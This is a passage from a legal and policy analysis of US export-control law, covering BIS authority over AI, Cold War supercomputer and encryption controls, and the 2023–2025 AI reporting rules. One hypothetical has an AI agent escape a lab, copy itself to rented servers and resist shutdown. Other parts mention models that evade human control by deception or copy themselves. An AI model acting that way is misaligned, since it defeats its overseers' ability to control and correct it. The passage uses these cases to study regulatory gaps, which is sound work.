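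The group might instead send questions to the model over the internet, without the weights leaving the United States. The US-person controls cover this case, because answering the questions is a service that may help with the weapon. Commerce would also have to refuse a license, because section 4813 requires it to deny one for any activity that would make a "material contribution" to a biological weapon.

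The company needs a license only if it has reason to suspect its customer or BIS has warned it, so someone must first identify the group. The evidence may be divided between intelligence agencies that know the group's members and a company that sees their questions. If the group runs a published model on its own computers, there may be no American whose conduct BIS can restrict.

### A rival army trains a model

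ECRA fits this case best. The army's model would add to another country's "military potential" under paragraph 1, and paragraph 2 covers military programs that pose a threat and the need to preserve American superiority. BIS can require licenses for the chips, put the army's suppliers on the Entity List, and control a change of user for chips already in a third country. Cremean adds that the rules cover some products made abroad with American technology or equipment.

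Since the 2022 amendment, the Act has also let BIS restrict Americans who help a foreign army with open-source software and foreign chips. CSET noted in 2023 that the administration had not said how or when it would use this power. The Act's requirement to refuse licenses for weapons work does not apply to this power, so BIS would have more discretion.

Refusing the chips would also reduce the danger of the army losing control of its model. BIS would not have to assess that danger, because the military purpose is reason enough to refuse. If the army has its own chips and engineers, with no American technology or help, the Act offers no way to stop it.

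### A developer publishes dangerous weights

Posting private data on the internet can be an export, according to LawAI. But model weights that anyone may download and share are "published", and published software generally falls outside BIS's regulations. BIS could try to narrow that exclusion by changing its own rules, without asking for public comment.

Sections 4813 and 4817 both exempt from control anything that a separate emergency-powers statute protects, including "informational materials". LawAI finds it uncertain whether model weights qualify. The First Amendment might also protect weights, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. LawAI suggests that the government would have a stronger case with weights than with other code, because weights tell a computer what to do but people cannot read them.

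CSET proposes using the US-person controls to avoid the constitutional problem, since they restrict what an American does rather than the information itself. This is convincing when a developer gives a model to a known weapons program, but much less so when the developer only publishes the weights, because banning that conduct means banning publication. LawAI is more cautious and says only that providing access to a model may count as unlawful support in some circumstances.

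BIS can put unpublished, proprietary software on its control list, usually without a serious First Amendment objection. But a license requirement can't recover a model's weights once people around the world have copied them.

### A model escapes its developer's control

In the last case, an AI agent escapes a test environment at a California laboratory, copies itself to rented servers in Ohio and resists attempts to shut it down. Nothing has left the country, and no one has released technology to a foreign person or supported a listed weapon or foreign service. BIS therefore could not use ECRA to order the servers shut down or to require a license for the laboratory's next training run.

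BIS would have some indirect powers. If the laboratory needed a license for foreign engineers to work with controlled technology, BIS could attach conditions, perhaps including better containment. But the laboratory could avoid those conditions by staffing the project with Americans. The licensing rule also covers only "technology or source code", and lawyers could argue over whether model weights are either.

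If the agent copied itself to a server in Singapore, its weights would have left the United States, and the definition of an export includes transmission "in any manner". If those weights required a license, BIS might try to fine the developer. The Act makes it unlawful to "cause" or "permit" a violation, and in the FedEx decision, the court accepted civil liability for unknowingly aiding one. But FedEx chose to carry the parcels, and a court might hesitate to find that a developer had exported something it was trying to contain. Any fine would come after the escape, though the prospect of one could encourage developers to be more careful.

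BIS could ask questions earlier, because Section 4813 lets Commerce demand information from Americans and foreigners when it needs it to carry out the Act. This power could justify asking whether foreign spies could steal a model's weights, or whether the model could send them abroad itself. It is a weaker basis for asking about accidents that would stay within the country. When the government required developers to report safety test results, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry to serve national defense.

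ECRA allows some safety work but does little to encourage it. Commerce must report annually to Congress on subjects such as licensing times, enforcement actions and the effect of controls on American technological leadership. None of these would show whether BIS had prevented an accident. BIS also cannot charge license applicants a fee, so it could not make them pay for testing their models.

### How far the purposes stretch

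ECRA does not define national security, and officials have used the phrase for dangers that no enemy caused. Moloney cites a deputy defense secretary who called climate change a national security issue. In 2018 BIS put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, most likely because it threatened the future of American chip manufacturing. The emergency-powers statute that presidents used before ECRA requires a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. Section 4811 does not, which supports the argument that it could cover accidents.

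"Foreign policy" may be broader still, as Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, shows. Commerce had put a textile company in Xinjiang on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the company denied. The company argued that section 4813 tied the list to the dangers at the start of paragraph 2, such as weapons and terrorism, and that human rights appeared only later in the paragraph. The court relied instead on a residual power that lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. Since protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, restricting exports to abusers helps to carry it out. (Cremean describes the FedEx suit as the only challenge to ECRA's application, which overlooks this case.)

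On this reasoning, a president could make preventing AI disasters a foreign policy goal, and BIS could then write that goal into its regulations and refuse chips to a reckless foreign laboratory. The legal basis would be firmer if the United States signed an international agreement on dangerous AI training, because paragraph 2 also allows controls that keep such commitments.

But the specific dangers in paragraph 2 involve weapons and hostile intent, and courts often read a general term in light of the words around it. A federal appeals court recently used that method, among others, to reject the Treasury Department's broad reading of "property" in the emergency-powers statute. Moloney also notes that two Supreme Court decisions on national security, one about terrorist groups and one about TikTok's Chinese owner, involved a foreign adversary.

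Moloney still expects courts to uphold BIS's broad use of the term after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the *Chevron* doctrine. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* may have little effect on ECRA, because Katsas had already held that *ultra vires* claims are harder to win than *Chevron* claims were. BIS could therefore probably restrict some exports because of catastrophic risk.

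Domestic accidents differ from the Xinjiang case, which gave Commerce another reason to restrict exports to a foreign company but did not make domestic conduct an export. The residual power extends only to carrying out an Act that covers exports and a short list of other activities. A government lawyer could argue that an AI accident in California would damage foreign relations or American technological leadership, but that argument would bring almost any American industry under export law, and Congress gave no sign that it wanted that.

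Under the broad reading, BIS would still have some leverage over American developers that build data centers abroad, but they could avoid it by building in the United States.

### Oversight under existing law

In a memorandum, LawAI considered whether the government could fully oversee advanced AI without new legislation, and its short answer was "no". It defined full oversight as tracking and licensing both the hardware and the creation of advanced models, and licensing their release. LawAI ranked export controls second in usefulness among eleven groups of existing powers, after the Defense Production Act. It thought export controls could contribute to licensing at all three stages, but did not list tracking among their uses.

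The memorandum says that export regulations could "in theory" require licenses for creating AI. This is realistic for a foreign developer that needs American chips. BIS could require a license from an American developer working at home only if the work involved a foreign employee or recipient, or had a link to a listed weapon or foreign service.

Cremean, whose work predates the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models, is more satisfied with the statute. She recommends narrow controls, preferably on activities rather than products because AI changes quickly, and attributes ECRA's limitations to uncertainty about AI rather than shortcomings in the law. That is plausible for sales to foreign armies and weapons programs, where BIS has ample authority and the hard part is deciding which models and buyers matter. But if a model escaped its developer's control in California, BIS would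 have no export to license, even if it knew exactly how dangerous the model was.

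## Supercomputer and encryption controls before AI

The Export Control Reform Act took much of its wording on military potential and foreign policy from the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. While the 1979 law was in force, the United States restricted exports of computers by speed and of encryption by strength. By 2002 it had raised the speed threshold for computers almost a thousandfold and dropped most of its limits on encryption. Officials neglected harms that mattered to the public in both cases, and for computers they also neglected the military danger that justified the controls.

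### Speed limits in the Cold War

Congress gave the president power over exports of militarily useful goods in 1940, after American companies had helped build up Japan's war industry. It kept this power in 1949 because it now feared the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. That year the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that coordinated their controls on sales to Communist countries.

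The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) includes a 1974 presidential decision on computer exports to communist countries. The decision raised the processing-speed limit for quick approval from 8 to 32 million bits per second. The buyer had to promise peaceful use, and the seller had to visit the computer regularly and report on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was among the officials who received the decision.

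The White House could set these conditions aside. In 1976 it let Control Data Corporation sell a computer to China without the usual safeguards. The Secretary of State thought the sale served American foreign policy, and the Secretary of Defense thought that, under special conditions, it would not add significantly to China's military strength. The Carter administration later refused to let the same company sell a Cyber 76 computer to Moscow. Time reported that Defense Department scientists had become alarmed because the Pentagon and the NSA used an earlier model to decipher codes and analyze the movements of Russian submarines.

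The 1979 act added a rule that officials could not require a license for goods available abroad in sufficient quantity and quality, unless the president decided that dropping the requirement would harm national security.

### A thousandfold rise

By the 1990s officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the measure BIS now uses for AI chips. They calculated the figure from a computer's design rather than by timing the computer on a real task. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 exporters needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and that the Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994.

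In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no license for tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2, which included South America and much of Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one, initially 2,000 MTOPS, for buyers linked to military or weapons programs. The rules effectively banned sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

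The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose quickly. In August 2000 the administration abolished the separate military limit, so the last three figures below apply to all buyers in the tier.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Machines this fast would be on sale worldwide by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Computer technology was changing very rapidly |
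| February 2000 | 20,000 | New mass-market processors would be impossible to control |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be common by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could increasingly link smaller computers together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors would be common by early 2002 |

The reasons all concern which computers buyers could get, and none addresses how buyers might use them. Some increase in the limit was unavoidable, because by 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 limit an exporter would have needed a license to sell some of them in China.

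### What officials could not justify

The 1996 limits rested mainly on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that computers below certain speeds were uncontrollable. The study was also supposed to assess how countries like China could use the machines for weapons, but its main author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary information.

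The Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had told it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories knew how high-speed computers could help other countries design nuclear weapons, but the officials who set the limits did not use this information. The officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to their own study, computers twice that fast were uncontrollable.

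Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was hard in China without government intelligence. Seventeen computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

In November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president also had to justify each new limit by reporting on foreign availability, all potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

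These reports did not provide what Congress had asked for. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. Defense officials said they had lacked the resources for an independent review. In 2002 GAO checked the claim that 32-processor servers would soon be common and found that only one of the ten manufacturers the president had listed was making them. Commerce had done no formal study because industry had made its case informally. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control. When the president replaced MTOPS with a new measure four years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found the report to Congress incomplete again.

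This resembles goal displacement, but commercial pressure seems to have mattered more than ease of measurement. Availability is easier to measure than a computer's contribution to a foreign weapon, yet officials did not measure it well. They could have called the ten manufacturers, as the auditors did, but they relied on an industry coalition whose letter had prompted the 2002 increase. They also gave more attention to lost sales than to the military danger, which Congress had told them to examine.

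The State Department replied that controls on single machines no longer worked because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO had said much the same in 2000, when clusters of ordinary parts could reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. That position is hard to reconcile with GAO's criticism of the 2002 increase as premature. However, clusters were harder to operate than large single machines, and a Defense Department analysis concluded that they were less capable. Even if the controls were failing, a study of military uses would have helped the United States prepare for those uses.

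### The effect on weapons programs

The controls probably slowed some military work. GAO found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. China, India and Russia could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. Their own machines lagged: American officials believed China's ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and one said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000.

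An Energy Department study that year concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear program most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. A country building its first simple bomb would need only personal computers. The controls could therefore delay advanced weapons but do little to stop a country from building its first bomb.

Analysts disagree about how much export controls contributed to such gaps. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked for all practical purposes. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb the technology it did get. James Lewis's *H200: A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by CEPA, says that the United States tried for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips but instead encouraged it to build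 its own industry. GAO's figures show that a gap existed while the controls were in force but do not establish its cause.

Officials also had little idea what buyers did with the computers. An inspector could confirm that a machine was in the right building, but Energy Department experts told GAO in 1998 that buyers could easily hide what the machine was computing. Finding out would have required costly and intrusive work by specialists, and the inspectors had no computer training. In early 2002, more than 700 required checks in China were still outstanding. An agency that wanted to know whether a foreign buyer was training a dangerous AI model would face a similar problem.

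### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the government legally classified most strong encryption as a munition, along with weapons. The State Department issued the export licenses, and the NSA reviewed products for the department. Before the 1970s the NSA largely controlled encryption policy, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

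This classification gave the State Department a lot of freedom. It could take as long as it liked over an application and refuse it on grounds as general as the national interest. It could ignore whether similar products were available abroad, and courts could not review its licensing decisions. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds for refusal. From 1992, mass-market software could qualify for Commerce's looser rules if it used approved encryption methods with 40-bit keys.

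Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one such key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. That machine could have tried every value in 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so trying them all at the same speed would have taken about 2,700 years. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

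The committee concluded that the controls had two main aims. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. The other was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to describe them in detail to get a license.

The controls did cause some delay. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and a study by Commerce and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Critics cited a company's survey that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but the committee thought separate encryption products were less convenient and many of the foreign ones were badly designed. The controls could not affect the major powers that built their own unbreakable systems.

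### Weaker security at home

No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but the export rules weakened it anyway. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption and gave away a weaker version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading it was more convenient.

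The rules also left American companies abroad more vulnerable to theft of their information. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational's office in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it harder to use there because the site had a Chinese owner.

National-security officials gave some weight to civilian harm, and let banks have strong encryption because they recognized that the world's financial system needed it. But banks were the main customers when officials created that exemption, and by 1996 many other businesses were starting to send financial information online. The NSA lost intelligence whenever a target adopted strong encryption, while weak encryption mostly harmed companies and users who had no part in licensing.

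The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had clearance to see classified evidence, argued that strong encryption would serve security as well as privacy, because it would protect the power grid, air traffic control and trade secrets from foreign governments. The committee recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export, but wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

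The browser example suggests that export law can affect what happens inside the United States. If AI developers preferred to sell the same product everywhere, a safety condition on exports could improve the version that Americans used. The condition would not affect a model that a developer kept for its own use.

### The move to Commerce and the relaxation of 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, where the bureau now called BIS took over licensing. Although Commerce is a civilian department, its controls still served the aims of the intelligence agencies and the police. Clinton's order exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test and gave the Justice Department, whose investigators wanted to read criminals' messages, a vote in licensing disputes. The NSA kept its influence through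 the Defense Department, to which it belongs. Commerce let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

Two lawsuits challenged the rules as limits on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. It ruled against the State Department's licensing system and then against the Commerce Department's, because both required permission to publish and lacked adequate safeguards. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so a larger panel could rehear the case.

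Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course. The Commerce Department allowed him to export the printed chapter containing the code but required a license for the electronic version. A district court sided with the government in 1998 because it saw code mainly as a functional device. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security could still justify restrictions and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

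In January 2000, Commerce relaxed its controls on encryption exports. Companies could then export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in all but seven countries after a single technical review, and could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post public encryption source code online after notifying Commerce's export bureau.

No final court decision forced this change. Software companies had complained for years, and members of Congress had introduced bills to loosen the controls. Lewis writes that foreign competitors had been displacing American software makers. The lawsuits added the risk that courts would strike down the rules, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the commercial pressure. Neither case was mainly about the harm that weak encryption did to users, so the public benefited largely because its interest in secure systems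 coincided with the interests of software companies and programmers.

The government kept the technical review when it relaxed the controls, so it could still learn about new products before companies exported them. A similar review of AI models could give officials safety information even if they rarely refused a license.

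## Safety reporting at the export-control bureau, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information about advanced AI models. The department had collected information about encryption products before, but this order also covered models that nobody planned to export. The job went to BIS. Some of the questions concerned loss of control over AI at American companies, so a security agency had taken on part of the catastrophic-risk objective.

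### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks, even if its developer had added safeguards. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws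 for powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third requires no foreign buyer or hostile user, and the Export Control Reform Act contains nothing like it.

Nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it, so the order relied on compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

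A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. About 50,000 chips would reach that speed if each performed 2,000 trillion operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, and at a third of that speed, in about five weeks.

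Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's civilian standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule did not require them to run the tests. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself would have had nothing to report on that point, so a company worried about legal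 risk might have preferred not to test.

### A survey power from the Korean War

The order cited the 1950 Defense Production Act (DPA) as authority for these reports but named no section. LawAI inferred from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that the main basis was section 705. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It doesn't require anything to cross a border, so BIS could question a laboratory in California about a model that would never leave its premises, which export law gave it little basis to do.

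BIS got the task because it already held this power. An earlier presidential order had delegated the power to Commerce, and Commerce had passed it on to BIS. The bureau normally uses it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces, often at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Its questionnaires ask about employment, finances, production and supply chains. According to LawAI, BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994. The bureau knew how to make companies answer and how to protect their secrets, but expertise in testing AI models was developing elsewhere in Commerce, at NIST.

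On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House had written the questions and set the date, so this speed mainly shows that BIS could carry out a clear order, though it also counts against the prediction that a security agency will be slow to ask about accidents. How BIS used the answers would be a better test. BIS has not disclosed how many companies replied or what their tests found, and the DPA generally forbids officials to publish such information, so outsiders cannot tell whether any answer changed a decision.

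### Safety questions with defense reasons

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. Each quarter, a company would have to tell BIS if it planned to conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete response, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

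BIS raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Dropping that requirement would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between buildings. BIS also planned a separate survey for biological models. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time each.

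The schedule suited a survey better than an emergency, because the proposal did not require a company to report a dangerous result at once. Suppose a developer told BIS on April 15 that it would start a large training run in June, and answered the first questions in May, before there was a model to test. If the run ended in late August and tests in September showed that the model could copy itself to other computers, the next regular notice would be due on October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the answers might not arrive until mid-November. The developer could have released the model in the meantime, although BIS could perhaps have asked sooner.

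BIS justified the system by the needs of the defense industry. It said the government had to know which models existed to make sure military suppliers had access to them. Weapons and other products that used unreliable models might cause fatal accidents, and hostile hackers might disable or manipulate them. Finally, the defense industry had to prepare for foreign adversaries or terrorists who used the models as weapons. BIS listed the self-replication tests under this last reason. It did not mention that a developer might lose control of its own model and harm the public, although its definition of a covered model still included the evasion of human control.

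A worry about systems escaping their makers had turned into a question about military supply, which resembles goal displacement. The law explains much of this change. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorizes collecting information only for the Act's purposes, and a rule with a broader safety rationale would have been easier to attack in court. BIS had some room to say more, though, because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security as well as military programs.

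BIS went beyond its instructions in one respect. The order lists three subjects, and BIS added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models or to national-security risks, although it attributed the addition to the order. This suggests that BIS was not determined to keep safety work to a minimum.

### Asking the cloud companies

Many developers rent their computing power, so the companies that supply it also know who is training large models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that these companies check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computation a customer has used without looking at its data or code. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of a computation threshold.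 Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would verify who owned and ran it, and report to the government if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile.

Officials could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. This is the scheme's main advantage over a chip export license, because a cloud provider can cut off computing power at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip or control its use once it is abroad.

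The paper gave both security and safety reasons for the scheme. The scheme would show whether companies linked to China's military were renting American chips. If the government made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could also check that a developer was complying before letting it train a large model. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tried to acquire computing power for itself, like a computer worm, and wanted providers to verify that each customer was a genuine legal entity. That would help with an escaped model only if the checks reached small customers, because running a copy of a model takes far less computation than training it and could stay well below a threshold designed for training.

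Egan and Heim recommended that a new Commerce unit, rather than BIS, regulate AI. The unit would draw on BIS, NIST and the Treasury office that fights money laundering, and would consult the Defense Department. BIS would require licenses for supplying large amounts of computing power to companies on its Entity List, and could add controls if a provider was serving a hostile army. This division makes sense because BIS knows how to investigate owners and punish evasion, while a separate unit could hire people to judge safety practices without competing with export enforcement for staff.

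Banking also supplied two warnings. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them, and reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began to split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide its training among several providers. Egan and Heim thought providers could share information to detect this, but competition law might restrict such sharing. Large developers that train models in their own data centers have no outside provider to check them, and covering them would probably have required another executive order.

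### Foreign customers and emergency powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a narrower rule for cloud providers on January 29, 2024. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal stemmed from an order President Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order responded to foreign hackers who were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. The legal basis was the emergency-powers statute, which requires a foreign threat. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that malicious cyber activity was still such a threat and that his own order extended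 the response to AI training. The proposal came from a BIS office that, according to WTTL's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*, protects American communications and information systems from foreign adversaries.

The two proposals would have given BIS different information about the same kind of training run.

| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Developer proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks | Section 705 of the DPA |
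| Who reports | American cloud providers | Developers and cluster owners in the United States |
| Subject of the report | Foreign customers | The company's own models and clusters |
| Deadline | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it | Quarterly, then 30 days to answer questions |
| Safety test results | Not in the standard report | Required if the company has them |
| Power to cut off computing | Yes, for foreign users linked to cyberattacks | None |

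A provider would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all its customers, but verified only its foreign customers. Its report on a training run would have included the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip, and any theft of model weights or similar security failure in the previous four years. BIS could then have asked about other risks to national security.

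If Commerce found that a foreign customer had a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could order providers to restrict or close the customer's accounts. It could do the same to customers in a country from which many people misused the services. An order would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it. Providers that deliberately broke the rules would face criminal fines of up to $1 million, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

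Some companies that commented on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers. The reporting also left a gap for catastrophic risk, because an American company could rent the same servers and train the same model without any report from the provider. BIS could act against a foreign customer who misused the cloud, but under section 705 it could only question an American developer whose model was escaping control.

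### Objections and replies

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists criticized the use of an industrial survey for what looked like safety regulation. LawAI did not share their legal conclusions but agreed that the order was unusual. Earlier surveys had recorded an industry at one moment, whereas this one would continue indefinitely. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even ordinary peacetime surveys of industry would intrude on Americans who owned and worked in businesses. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects more generally that presidents of both parties have used an increasingly broad idea of national defense to intervene in the economy.

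Critics also argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found both arguments legally doubtful because the reporting duty did not stop anyone from producing and the wording of section 705 does not require an emergency. The indefinite schedule was probably easier to challenge, because a court might have asked why the government needed reports every quarter to administer the Act. BIS answered that AI was changing so quickly that a single survey would soon be out of date. No company had sued when LawAI wrote its memorandum, so no court had considered these arguments.

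Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models while still covering harmless ones. Egan and Heim had accepted this and recommended regular reviews. The order also told Commerce to update its thresholds, though an agency can only do this well if it compares them with what the models can do.

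A more serious weakness was that the proposed reporting rule gave BIS no power to act on a bad report. It set no safety standard for models, and BIS could not have used it to stop training or delay a release, even if a company reported that its model deceived testers and copied itself. Officials could have warned other agencies, put pressure on the company or asked Congress for a law. Export controls would rarely have helped with a model that the company kept in the United States. The government might in theory have used the DPA's priorities and allocations powers to divert the company's chips to other work, but LawAI thought such an aggressive use unlikely.

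A defender could reply that officials have to learn what laboratories are building before they can write sensible rules. Egan and Heim made a similar argument for their scheme, which they expected to build the government's knowledge of AI. The argument is reasonable for a first step, provided that someone able to judge the test results reads them and that Congress or the president is willing to act on them. The proposal included an estimate of the hours companies would spend on their answers, but no plan for the staff to evaluate them.

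### Revocation and the present law

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had sent out its survey less than a year earlier. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the developer rule as unfinished in November 2024. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

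Revoking Biden's order did not remove all the legal authority for the reports and identity checks. Section 705 was older than the order, and the identity checks for cloud customers rested mainly on Trump's own 2021 order. A new administration that wanted the reports could have kept asking for them. Their disappearance therefore reflects the president's priorities more than BIS's, and it shows how little protection a safety task has when it depends on an executive order. The Congressional Research Service finds some similar tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026, but that order expands voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

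The DPA was due to expire in September 2025, according to LawAI, but the government has continued to use it. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported in June that the president had invoked it to address shortages in weapons production. In October the administration announced up to $150 million in DPA money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). BIS is also still surveying industry. On November 16, 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

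## Chip controls from October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

While BIS was drafting safety questions for American developers under the Defense Production Act, it was also tightening chip export controls aimed at foreign armies, weapons programs and surveillance agencies. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of the most powerful closed models and required strict security at data centers abroad. The rule would have reduced some catastrophic risks as a by-product, but BIS never enforced it.

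### Chips for foreign armies

In October 2022, BIS followed its August letter, which bound only Nvidia, with a rule that applied to every seller. The rule required a license to send advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. In a passage that LawAI quotes, BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

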